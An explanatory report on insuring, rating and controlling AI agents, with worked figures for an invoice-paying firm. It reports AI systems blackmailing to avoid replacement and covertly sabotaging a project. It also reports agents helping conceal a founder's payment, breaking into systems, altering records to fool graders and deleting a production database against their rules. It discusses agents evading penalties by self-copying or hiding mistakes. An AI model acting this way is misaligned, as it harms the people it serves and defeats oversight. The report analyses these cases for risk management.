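Insurers have little basis for estimating how often an AI agent will cause a loss. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the expected loss could plausibly be anywhere from zero to $600,000 a year. Insurers would normally use claims from other firms to narrow that range, but there are too few. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead using traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, in a method called trace-economic underwriting.

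Their unit of insurance is a single job for a particular customer, because the same action can be harmless in a test system and ruinous in a bank. Software sorts each step in the trace into a type, such as reading, writing, deleting or moving money, and scores it:

score = irreversibility × weighted sum of (how much it affects, uncertainty, timing, how clearly the agent caused it).

Reading a file scores zero because it changes nothing. The method then combines the average score with the scores of the most dangerous steps, converts the result into a probability of loss, and multiplies this by the money at stake, after any deductible and limit. The premium is

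P = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × average loss in the worst 5% of cases,

where θ and λ set the size of the loading.

In the paper's worked example, a coding agent repairs a program and then moves a company's live database to a new format without a trial run. These are the only two of its ten steps that change anything. The method estimates a 22.1% chance of a loss with $29,200 at stake, for an expected loss of $6,453. The average loss in the worst cases is $18,327. The premium is 1.05 times the expected loss, plus 0.3 times the worst-case average, plus $50 for administration, which comes to $12,324. A company would have little reason to pay that for one job when, on the paper's assumptions, a person could review it for about $80, so the calculation is more useful as a warning to stop the agent than as a price.

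Across 25,000 simulated jobs, pricing insurance from traces of the agent's work cut the average pricing error to $569, from $17,700 under a flat price for every user of a product. The flat price made low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 a job to subsidise financial work, which would drive them away. More accurate prices alone did not reduce the worst losses, which fell only when the traces also triggered reviews. On 1,000 real coding traces, reviewing 18.8% of jobs cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%.

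These figures make the method look better than it is. Xu and colleagues generated the simulated traces from each job's true risk, with some noise added, so the traces were bound to reveal it. In a separate check on 5,000 real coding runs, the risk score ranked a failed run above a successful one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even for the real traces, the dollar losses came from the researchers' rules, not from insurers' claims. Experts accepted 295 of 300 of these labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules are sensible but not that the amounts are right. Xu and colleagues say their results are not final rates.

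Their method works only for an agent with a defined role and limited permissions, whose jobs are similar to one another. It suits the illustrative firm in this respect, because paying invoices is such a role. They consider a general-purpose agent uninsurable on its own, because its jobs may not be comparable.

### When every customer fails together

Even correctly priced policies can ruin an insurer if all its customers lose money at once. Suppose 100 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing 1 million dollars. If their losses are independent, the insurer expects one loss a year. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year differs from the average, is √(100 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about one loss.

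Now suppose all 100 firms use one model and fail together. In 99 years out of 100 the insurer owes nothing, and in the other it owes 100 million dollars. The average is still 1 million dollars a year, but the standard deviation is 100 million × √(0.01 × 0.99), or nearly 10 million dollars.

| | Independent losses | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims a year | 1 million dollars | 1 million dollars |
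| Standard deviation | About 1 million | About 10 million |
| Money needed to pay claims in 999 years out of 1,000 | 5 million | 100 million |
| Yearly premium per firm | 14,000 dollars | 90,000 dollars |

The premiums include an assumed 8% annual return for investors on the money they set aside, but not administrative costs. Few firms would pay 90,000 dollars a year to avoid a loss that averages 10,000.

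An insurer can normally reduce its risk of a bad year by selling more policies. If it covers 10,000 firms with independent losses instead of 100, the standard deviation of the average loss per firm falls from about $10,000 to $1,000. But if the same failure affects every firm, the standard deviation stays near $100,000 however many policies the insurer sells.

Real cases will fall between fully independent losses and a single shared failure. A faulty update reaches every customer on the same day, but the firms give their agents different instructions and payment limits, and a fraudster has to send each firm an invoice. Even a correlation of 0.1 between any two firms' losses more than triples the standard deviation for the 100 firms, to 3.3 million dollars. An insurer can reduce this risk by spreading its customers across models. If the firms are split into four groups of 25, each group uses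 a different model, and the models fail independently, the standard deviation is about 5 million dollars, half that of a single shared failure.

Leung and colleagues expect insurers to start by capping what they pay for any one developer's failure, or by excluding such failures. If the insurer in the example capped its total payout at 20 million dollars, each firm would get 200,000 of the million it had lost. Before relying on a dedicated policy, a firm should check whether it contains such a cap or exclusion and what happens if the insurer fails, since many of these policies are of a type that protects buyers differently in an insolvency.

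### Pools and public backstops

Firms could also insure one another through a mutual pool, in which members share ordinary losses and buy outside cover for very large ones. A pool of companies that all pay invoices could share records of what went wrong and set standards for members' agents. But pooling would not protect members from a failure they all share. If all 100 firms in the example formed a pool and used the same model, they would still have to cover the 100 million dollars in losses themselves in the bad year. The pool would have to admit firms that use other models, or find someone outside the pool to cover the largest losses.

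Investors could cover losses caused by AI agents by buying catastrophe bonds, which pay a high return but lose their value if a specified disaster occurs. A hurricane bond can use wind speed as its trigger, but there is no agreed equivalent for AI. A bond that paid out when a model went offline for a day would not compensate firms whose agent had stayed online and paid forged invoices.

A government can borrow after a disaster and recover the money through premiums over decades, which is longer than a private insurer can wait. The United States has shared the cost of large terrorist attacks with insurers since 2002 under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Suppose that under a similar scheme, private insurers covered the first 20 million dollars of losses from the shared failure and the government covered the other 80 million, charging only its expected cost of 800,000 dollars a year. Under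 the same assumptions as before, each firm's premium would fall from 90,000 to 26,000 dollars.

Taxpayers would then carry an 80-million-dollar risk without the return that investors would demand for it. They might also subsidise carelessness, since developers would have less to fear from a fault in a popular model, and firms would have less reason to avoid depending on one. Leung and colleagues rate this danger as higher for a public backstop than for any alternative, and say the backstop would need deductibles and rules against free-riding. The government could also charge developers a levy that rises with the number of insured firms using their model. A public backstop would be hard to get through a legislature, and Leung and colleagues expect it to be the last option adopted, because no shared AI failure has yet caused losses large enough to make legislators act.

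## Reputation and punishment

Insurers find it hard to price coverage for AI agents because agents have short histories and few recorded losses. A firm choosing an agent for its accounts department also has little history to go on. When it hires a clerk, it can ask former employers how the clerk behaved, and the clerk knows that future employers may ask this firm. A work record therefore informs the next employer and gives the worker something to lose. An AI agent's record can still inform a firm about past mistakes, even if the agent has no stake in its own future.

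### What an agent's record shows

If the illustrative firm's agent paid all 50,000 of last year's invoices correctly, that record would be far more precise evidence than any reference for a clerk. Customers can also combine their records, because copies of an agent behave alike. A hundred firms of this size would process 20,000 invoices a day between them, so they would complete the 3,700 clean trials in about an hour and a half, compared with almost four weeks for one firm. But they would have to share their results, and some errors would surface only months later.

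An agent's record, like a test result, applies only to the combination of model, instructions and tools that produced it. If one of these changes, part of the record no longer applies.

| Change | What last year's record still shows |
|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the model | Little, since the new model may fail on different invoices |
| The firm rewrites the instructions | Probably that the agent can read invoices, but not how it applies the new rules |
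| The firm gives the agent an email account | How it makes payments, but nothing about what it writes to suppliers |
| The owner sells the agent's registered name | Nothing, if the buyer runs a different agent under it |

A clerk who learns new software is still the person described in their job reference. But in AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5 and its successor behaved so differently that either one's record would have been a badly misleading guide to the other.

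A customer often can't tell whether an agent has changed. RNWY, a website that rates agents, lists proof of which model an agent is running and proof that the agent answering today is the one that earned the score as not yet available. For now, the firm's own logs are its best record, if each entry includes the versions of the model, instructions and tools in use.

### A public registry and its ratings

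A firm with no logs of its own might look for other people's ratings. *ERC-8004* is a standard for publishing them on Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly). An owner registers an agent in one registry and receives a token linked to a file that describes what the agent does and how to reach it. Customers can post feedback in a second registry. A third is for independent checks of the agent's work, for example by someone who repeats the job. The owner can sell the token, and the ratings go with it.

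The standard has been in use since January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected every registration and piece of feedback on three blockchains up to 13 May and found no working version of the registry for independent checks.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
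| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

To find coordinated reviewers, the researchers grouped reviewers' wallets by the account that first funded them. This is indirect evidence, since a company could fund wallets for many honest customers. But reviewers in the largest groups also went through long lists of agents, giving the same scores with the same labels. Where an agent had other reviews, the flagged ones typically raised its score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

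The scores would be hard to use even if every reviewer were honest, because reviewers enter whatever number they like. Some give marks out of 5 and others out of 100, and more than 700 entries on Base record an agent's revenue in dollars. The registry can average all of these together. If n entries average m, a single new entry of

(n + 1)t − nm

moves the average to any target t. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 entries averaging 99.9, and one entry of about −155,000 would have reduced its score to zero.

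Capping each rating at 100 would stop that attack but not a slower one. Raising the average of n ratings from m to t would then take n(t − m)/(100 − t) perfect scores. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 would need ten perfect scores to reach 90, which would cost less than 3 cents in total at the median price on Base of 0.27 cents each. Half of the rated agents needed only one perfect score. Xiong and colleagues compare this price with the payments that agents on Base had received. The median was 70 cents, 259 times the cost of faking a score with one rating.

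The standard acknowledges that fake reviewers can inflate ratings but leaves filtering to others. Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring proof of payment, using the median rating instead of the average, and limiting the influence of reviewers who share a funder. These changes would help, although an owner could still pay its own agent, get the money back and post a review. *AgentValve* (2026) warns against letting software turn such a score directly into a payment decision, because the rating system doesn't limit the amount at risk. The illustrative firm would be unwise to choose an accounts-payable agent by its score.

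Other services rely on facts that are harder to fake. RNWY takes into account the age of the owner's wallet, which scores 100 if it is over a year old and zero if it is under a day old. According to theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, the credit-reporting company Experian links an agent to a verified human and scores its behaviour. The analysts object that a business whose agents need another company's score to operate becomes dependent on that company and its prices.

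### Cheap new names

Even honest ratings don't restrain an agent that can escape a bad rating by taking a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses this problem for people on the early internet. In its model, players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, they earn nothing. A fraction α of the players leaves after each round, and everyone can see each name's history.

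With permanent names, players can cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the previous round. A player who cheats gains an extra 1 in that round but, if still in the game, gets −1 instead of 1 in the next, a loss of 2. If α is the share of players who leave each round, cheating brings no net gain as long as 1 ≤ 2(1 − α), which holds when α is no more than half. If new names are free, a cheater can take one, and other players will cooperate with them as a newcomer, so they keep the gain without the loss.

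If all players agreed to stop cooperating forever as soon as anyone cheated, a single accidental mistake would end cooperation for the whole community. A more robust solution is for newcomers to accept bad treatment until they have built a reputation, although this means that honest newcomers are treated badly too. Friedman and Resnick prove that, when players occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement achieves much more cooperation.

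This implies a limit on what a bad reputation can cost. The penalty for misconduct is at most the value of a good name or the cost of a new identity, including any dues, whichever is smaller. Suppose an agent's good name brings its owner 50,000 dollars of future business, and registering a new agent costs 10 dollars. If customers trust new agents, the owner loses only 10 dollars by misbehaving. If new agents must first spend six months on small invoices, giving up 20,000 dollars of income, the owner loses 20,010 dollars. But an owner who can buy a high rating for less than a cent can skip the six months. A human clerk who wanted a fresh start would have to forge an identity, a degree and references, and risk prosecution.

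Friedman and Resnick also propose certificates that give each person a single, irreplaceable name within a community without revealing who they are. For AI agents, the certificate would have to go to the owner, because an owner can create new agents at will. The owner would then carry the record of all its agents. The illustrative firm can apply the same idea when it chooses a vendor by asking about failures in everything the vendor has sold, not only the current product.

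### A credit record for agents without owners

Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, argues for an AI credit system. Lopez founded the AI Rights Institute, which campaigns for legal and economic frameworks for AI. Lopez argues that California could sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion because the agents belonged to OpenAI, but that an agent might open its own digital wallet, copy itself to a rented server and keep running without an owner. Lopez acknowledges that nobody has documented such an agent, but thinks current technology would allow one.

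AI Rights Institute's *What We Believe and What We Don't Believe* bases this approach on AI systems' need for computing power, which they get from human suppliers. If suppliers could owe damages for a malicious agent's acts, they would have a reason to check an agent's record before serving it, and an agent with a bad record would struggle to keep running. In AI Rights Institute's *Google DeepMind Says ...We're Not Crazy?*, Lopez adds that agents would carry insurance and could "die economically" if they broke their commitments.

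The institute has an interest in the idea because it is building RNWY. The scheme would also need almost every supplier to take part, because an agent needs only one that doesn't check. An agent that can copy itself could presumably escape a bad record by registering under another name.

### What could an agent lose?

A penalty deters misconduct when

p × L > G,

where p is the chance of detection, L is the loss that follows and G is the gain. Suppose a clerk could steal 20,000 dollars, with a 50% chance that the firm would find out. A clerk who was caught would lose 150,000 dollars in wages, legal costs and future earnings. The expected loss is 75,000 dollars, so a clerk who thinks it through doesn't steal. The penalty would still be large enough if the chance of detection fell to 14%.

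If an agent diverted the same 20,000 dollars, the firm and others could respond in ways that resemble the clerk's punishment, but someone other than the agent would suffer the consequences.

| What the clerk loses | Nearest equivalent for an agent | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Job and wages | The firm switches the agent off | The firm, which needs a replacement, and the vendor, which loses 60,000 dollars a year in fees |
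| Good references | Customers post bad ratings | Whoever owns the agent's name |
| Money, through a fine or repayment | A court orders a company to pay | The firm, vendor or developer |
| Freedom | The developer withdraws the model | The developer |

For the agent itself, L is zero, and even certain detection would not change that.

G is different too, because an agent has no use for 20,000 dollars. Cheong and colleagues note that bribes and promises of future business can turn a human agent against the principal, whereas AI agents that end up serving outsiders do so without self-interest. This removes the usual motive for theft, but it also means that penalties would prevent fewer of an agent's failures. An agent that obeys instructions hidden in an invoice doesn't recognise that it is doing wrong, so a threat would help no more than it would with a clerk fooled by a forged letter. Deterrence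 matters mainly when an agent knows a rule and breaks it to finish the job, as several models did in AISI's replays.

Software can record everything an agent does, but somebody has to search the records to detect misconduct. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of security tests, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August.

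DeBardeleben calls the difference between the clerk's position and the agent's "accountability asymmetry". Correcting a model changes the system or what it has access to, whereas punishing a person works because people can foresee punishment and want to avoid it. *OpenAI Says Its Rogue AI Agent Didn’t Just Hack Hugging Face* (Gil, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted an internal research prototype that had taken part and restricted access to it. These measures keep the prototype from taking part in another intrusion, but they would have worked as a punishment only if the prospect of them had influenced its choices in July.

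Better foresight would not solve this problem, because an agent can foresee a consequence without bearing it. DeBardeleben describes an agent that predicts that loosening a numerical check will hide a fault in a simulation, but loosens it anyway because the deployment rewards finished runs. Correction does have one advantage over punishment, because a successful correction changes every copy of the model, while dismissing a dishonest clerk only warns the other clerks.

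### How models react to threats

Cheong and colleagues think liability cannot deter AI agents, while Arbel and colleagues expect a system with goals to respond to penalties. The disagreement is partly about timing, since an agent with nothing to lose now could own something later. It also depends on how models behave when they expect to lose something, which is an empirical question.

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* provides some evidence. Each of 16 models played an agent that managed a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. The model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it later that day. The scenario was designed to make honest options look hopeless. For example, the executive's superiors were out of reach. In some versions, the model's instructions also conflicted with the company's new direction.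 In others, the only threat was replacement by a better model with the same goals.

The table shows how often six of the models resorted to blackmail in 100 runs of each version.

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
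| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |

No model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict. The prospect of replacement therefore affected the behavior of many models, though not GPT-4.1. Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from a wish to survive and how much from bad reasoning about what the company needed.

The study shows that a threat can provoke misconduct when misconduct looks like the way to escape it. A clerk who has received notice of dismissal is in a similar position, which is why a careful employer cancels the clerk's login before giving notice. The study did not test deterrence, because the company was going to replace the model however well it behaved. A test of deterrence would make replacement the penalty for blackmail, then vary its severity and the chance of detection.

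When researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, even though the instruction carried no penalty. The model also blackmailed more often when it concluded that the situation was real. In a version that asked it to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55.1% of those runs, compared with 6.5% of the runs in which it concluded that it was in a test.

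These models are now several generations old. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic has since made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but they report other failures in newer models from several developers. In one simulation, an agent had objected to a research project, and the project leader had limited where it could post, saying this was not a punishment. Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that open resistance would fail and secretly undermined the work. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times covertly. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered covertly, although they often interfered openly. The researchers did not run a version without the restriction, so the result does not show that the restriction caused the secrecy.

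Another of their simulations is closer to accounts payable. A founder who had paid himself 35,000 dollars while closing down a start-up asked GPT-5.5 to help with the final payments to investors. The model sent investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved. When an investor questioned the figure, the model drafted an explanation that left out the founder's payment to himself, and it later replaced the entry in the accounts with a vague one. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the board minutes. A human bookkeeper would have had a selfish reason to stop earlier, since helping to hide the money could lead to prosecution. In another run of the same simulation, GPT-5.5 warned the investors without telling the founder. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures, and they advise against treating their figures as failure rates for ordinary use.

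### Giving agents something to lose

If agents misbehave partly because they have nothing at stake, the law could give them something to lose. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can assign separately. An agent could be subject to sanctions without having a vote and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious. The paper's model is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship when its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, and sell it if the owner doesn't appear and pay. A court could similarly seize an agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software.

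Such sanctions could be graduated. A court might take part of an agent's funds for a first offence, then lower its spending limit, then suspend it, and shut it down only as a last resort. Milder steps would suit ordinary mistakes and leave the agent with something to lose next time.

Arresting a ship works because the owner wants it back, and because the court can sell it if the owner doesn't appear. An ownerless agent's funds could compensate a victim in the same way, whether or not the agent had anticipated the seizure. The software is harder to seize than a ship, which can be in only one port, because an arrested agent may have copies running elsewhere.

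DeBardeleben's more basic objection is that an agent that wanted to preserve itself might resist shutdown or hide its defects, so trying to recreate punishment would turn a problem of delegation into one of evasion. He adds that most agents in use today have no lasting interest in preserving themselves, so developers would have to give them the motive for evasion.

Suppose an agent controls 50,000 dollars of its own and would lose 10,000 for misdirecting a payment. If it reports the mistake, it loses the 10,000. If it hides the mistake and the chance of discovery is 50%, it loses 5,000 on average. For reporting to be the better choice, the penalty for a hidden mistake has to exceed the penalty for a reported one divided by the chance of discovery. That threshold is 20,000 dollars here, but if the chance of discovery is only 10%, it rises to 100,000 dollars, twice what the agent has. Employers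 who punish clerks harshly for honest mistakes have the same problem, but an agent might be able to delete the bank's records, which a clerk can't do. Some agents have already tried to tamper with records when much less was at stake. In the Hugging Face incident, as Lopez notes, OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own records to fool the software that graded them.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) draw the opposite lesson from the danger of conflict. They argue that if powerful AI systems have no rights, humans and AI systems will each do best by permanently disabling the other, even if they suffer heavy losses. In their view, letting AI systems hold property, make contracts and sue would give both sides more to gain from dealing with each other. This argument concerns AI systems strong enough to threaten people, which an invoice agent is not. These rights also would not remove the incentive to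 hide a mistake, because an agent with a profitable legal business has a reason both to avoid open conflict and to conceal anything that might make it lose the business.

### Whom the penalties reach

For now, penalties can influence an agent only through people and companies, as with the lawsuits against OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. Companies can also lose customers, which may matter more to them than a modest fine.

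Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers that each pay 60,000 dollars a year, and it discovers a fault that sometimes misdirects payments. Repairing the fault would cost 2 million dollars. If the fault became public, a tenth of the customers would leave, and the vendor would lose 6 million dollars a year in revenue. If the fault has a 50% chance of becoming public, the expected loss is 3 million dollars and the repair is worth making. If the chance is only 20%, the expected loss is 1.2 million dollars and the vendor saves money by leaving the fault alone. Private arbitration and unpublished test results therefore weaken the deterrent, while public incident reports strengthen it.

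In response to this pressure, the developer can train the next model to behave differently, and the vendor or deployer can restrict what the agent can do. The blackmail study suggests that the first response can work. Claude Opus 4's behaviour attracted wide attention, and Anthropic later reported much better results. But Anthropic had looked for the problem and published it voluntarily, so it might have fixed it without outside pressure. OpenAI also has a reputation to protect, yet in AISI's exercises its newer models attempted more attacks than its older ones.

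Commercial pressure also pushes vendors to fix the failures that customers notice. A vendor hears quickly about an agent that stops working on the last day of the quarter, but may never hear about one that overpays a supplier. If developers train a model against the misconduct they catch, it may learn to behave well, or only to avoid detection. Even when a correction works, a three-month wait for the next version would mean the illustrative firm's agent handled another 12,500 invoices with the old fault. DeBardeleben accepts that companies should be liable, but argues that unless liability produces controls and records before the agent acts, it only settles who pays afterwards.

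Inside the firm, the penalty is likely to fall on the accounts manager who put the agent to work. Like the clerk, the manager has a job, a professional reputation and perhaps 150,000 dollars to lose, so the deterrence condition applies in full to the manager's own decisions. Suppose skipping the tests after an update carries a 10% chance of a serious loss and dismissal. The manager's expected cost is 15,000 dollars, which is a good reason to run the tests. But the threat of dismissal cannot deter a manager from approving a bad payment they never saw. If the agent releases 200 payments a day and the manager sees five, the threat can make the manager more careful with those five and with the agent's settings, but not with the other 195.

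## Limits on authority and human review

A manager who sees only five of 200 payments can't stop a bad one among the rest, and nobody can fine or jail the agent that made it. But the firm can limit what the agent can do and check what it did. Employers do the same with staff, restricting a new clerk's access to the bank account rather than relying on the threat of prison.

*Barings, Boeing, and Bots* likens giving work to an AI agent to human delegation and outsourcing. Two precautions used with human workers carry over better than most. The first is separation of duties, in which one employee registers suppliers, another approves invoices and a third releases the money, so that a thief needs an accomplice. The British bank Barings collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore who also ran the office that settled his trades, hid losses of more than 800 million pounds. The second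 is probation, during which an employer watches a new clerk more closely and allows them to do less.

### What the agent could lose in a day

The illustrative firm pays 200 invoices a day, averaging 4,000 dollars each. If someone compares the payments with the bank's records every evening, the agent can misdirect 800,000 dollars before anyone notices. If someone does this once a week, the figure is 4 million. In general,

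largest loss = amount the agent can release in a day × days between checks.

The figure of 800,000 dollars is based on invoices of normal size. An agent that could choose the amount might send the whole bank balance in one payment, so the firm also needs a cap on each payment and on each day's total.

To send money to a stranger, the agent has to pay an account that the firm hasn't paid before. Suppose the bank blocks payments to new payees beyond a total of 20,000 dollars a day unless a person approves them. The most the firm can lose this way in a day then falls from 800,000 dollars to 20,000. That limit holds whether the agent is honest, badly tested, trying to steal or obeying instructions hidden in an invoice.

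A known supplier with a new bank account has to count as a new payee, or a fraudster could ask the agent to update the account details. The payment limit has to apply to the day's total, because 200 payments of 4,000 dollars would each fall under a limit of 20,000. It also has to apply to the firm's bank account and not to each copy of the agent, since ten copies with a limit of 20,000 dollars each could send 200,000. The agent must not be able to edit the limit or the list of known payees.

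The agent could still pay a genuine supplier twice or pay an inflated invoice. Ordinary software can block a second payment against the same order, and the firm at least knows who has the money. Regular checks are still necessary because losses can add up under a daily limit. The frauds in ACFE's data typically lasted 12 months, and a limit of 20,000 dollars a day would allow a loss of 5 million dollars over 250 working days.

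These limits take up staff time. If ten of the day's 200 invoices come from new payees, and a person needs ten minutes to approve each one by phoning the supplier on an independently sourced number, the approvals take 100 minutes.

| Daily limit on unapproved payments to new payees | Most the agent can send them unapproved in a day | Approvals on an ordinary day | Staff time a year |
|---|---|---|---|
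| None | 800,000 dollars | 0 | None |
| 40,000 dollars | 40,000 dollars | 0 | Almost none |
| 20,000 dollars | 20,000 dollars | 5 | 208 hours |
| 8,000 dollars | 8,000 dollars | 8 | 333 hours |
| Zero | Nothing | 10 | 417 hours |

A limit of 40,000 dollars, the normal daily amount for new payees, removes 95% of the exposure and costs almost nothing. Lowering the limit from 20,000 dollars to zero doubles the staff time. Five suppliers a day also have to wait until the approver is free. If the approver is ill on the last day of the quarter, the queue could hold up deliveries, so the firm needs a deputy approver.

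### Narrow permissions and a second approver

A spending limit covers only payments. To limit other kinds of damage, the firm should give the agent only the access its job requires. An invoice agent needs to read the invoice mailbox, look up orders and request payments, but not to register suppliers, delete records or write to customers.

In practice, agents often get much more. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten practitioners and surveyed 370 executives who make decisions about AI governance. They report that an agent usually runs with the access of the person who created it. One interviewee in healthcare described how a colleague who wasn't allowed to see patient records could get them through the agent of someone who was. If the accounts manager sets up the invoice agent under their own account, any junior clerk who can message the agent may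 be able to use the manager's powers.

In the survey, 80.2% of executives rated automatic blocks on agents that violate policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of audit trails. These figures show what executives want, not how well the measures work. The researchers work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software.

For the riskiest actions, the firm can require approval from a second party. A copy of the same agent is a poor choice, because an invoice that fools one copy will probably fool the other. The approval should also arrive through a channel the agent can't use, such as the approver's phone, because otherwise the agent might approve its own request.

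### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database, an AI agent deleted the company's main database on 24 April 2026. The founder, Crane, described what happened in a post the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent came from the coding tool Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found that a credential didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. It needed an access token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the job.

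PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent sent a single command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. This deleted the production database and the backups in the same volume in nine seconds.

The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the instructions clearly failed to prevent the deletion. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had.

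The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were still being billed although their accounts no longer existed.

Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account. When a person deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company kept the data for 48 hours in case they changed their mind, but it deleted the volume at once when a program sent the same command. Railway also had disaster backups at another site, but the deletion made them look unavailable. Crane confirmed that Railway eventually recovered the data, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's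 entire database*.

Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that customers could create tokens limited to a single project, but conceded that the website didn't make this option obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

| Missing safeguard | What happened at PocketOS | Equivalent for the illustrative firm |
|---|---|---|
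| Narrow permission | A token for managing domains could delete databases | The agent's login can't register payees |
| Second approval | Railway carried out the command immediately | A person confirms each new bank account above the limit |
| Time to undo | Programs didn't get the 48 hours that people got | Payments to new payees wait overnight |
| Separate copy | The backups that PocketOS could see were in the deleted volume | The firm keeps payment records where the agent can't reach them |

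PocketOS and its customers bore the loss. Crane had contacted lawyers, but neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions compensation. Vendors' standard terms rarely offer much. The data was recovered later, but that didn't help a rental company that had turned customers away on Saturday.

Railway fixed the most serious gap within days by extending its 48-hour undo period to deletions by programs (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). Bank transfers are usually harder to reverse, so a firm has to put the delay before the payment. If payments to new payees wait overnight and someone checks them in the morning, the firm can cancel a wrong one before the money leaves, although new suppliers get paid a day later.

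Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself and suggests making the user type the volume's name, but an agent can do that too. Crane's other suggestions, such as approval by text message, would be safer if the agent can't read the messages.

### Widening authority in stages

A firm can give its agent very little authority at first and add more as evidence accumulates, as an employer does with a clerk on probation.

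| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft payments for a person to release | 1,000 drafts without an error (one week) |
| 2 | Pay known suppliers up to 5,000 dollars an invoice | 3,700 payments without an error (almost four weeks) |
| 3 | Pay known suppliers normal amounts, and new payees up to 20,000 dollars a day in total | None, but daily checks continue |

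The evidence from one stage has to be relevant to the next. Payments to known suppliers reveal little about how the agent handles new payees, so during the second stage it should also draft payments to them for a person to check. At ten drafts a day, reaching 1,000 would take 100 working days. The firm can wait about five months, or accept weaker evidence and keep the daily limit low.

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a mathematical rule for adjusting an AI system's authority as evidence about it changes. In the paper's experiments, the system's authority barely moved when only its stated confidence changed, but it did respond to the accuracy of the system's past forecasts. The invoice agent's authority should likewise depend on bank records and suppliers' complaints, not on the agent's reported confidence of 99%. Its authority must also be able to fall, and the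 agent should return to the first stage when the vendor replaces the model.

A person on probation may behave well only until it ends, and an agent with a good record could be doing the same. So the firm should keep the daily limit even after a long run of correct payments.

### Commitments that software enforces

At best, a vendor contract provides money after something has gone wrong. Researchers are trying to replace some contractual promises with software that sits between the agent and its tools and blocks any action that would break the agreement.

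*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) begins with a case from late 2025. Two of the four agents in a research system spent eleven days asking each other for clarification, and the team running them received a $47,000 bill. No one had set a budget or a stopping rule. To prevent such failures, Ye and Tan propose a contract with seven parts, C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ).

| Part | What it specifies | Example for the invoice agent |
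|---|---|---|
| I | Inputs | Invoices with an order number |
| O | Outputs and their minimum quality | A payment matched to an order |
| S | Permitted tools | The order database and payment tool, but not email |
| R | Resources | 20 dollars of computing and 200 payments |
| T | Time | Eight hours |
| Φ | Conditions for success | The agent has paid every invoice or passed it to a person |
| Ψ | Conditions for stopping | The budget or time runs out, or the manager cancels |

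An agent can delegate parts of the job to other agents under separate contracts, but their combined budgets can't exceed the original one. If ten copies of an agent share a $20,000 limit equally, each gets $2,000. Telling an agent its remaining budget may encourage it to spend less, but agents sometimes ignore this information. A separate program therefore tracks what the agent uses and stops it when it reaches a limit.

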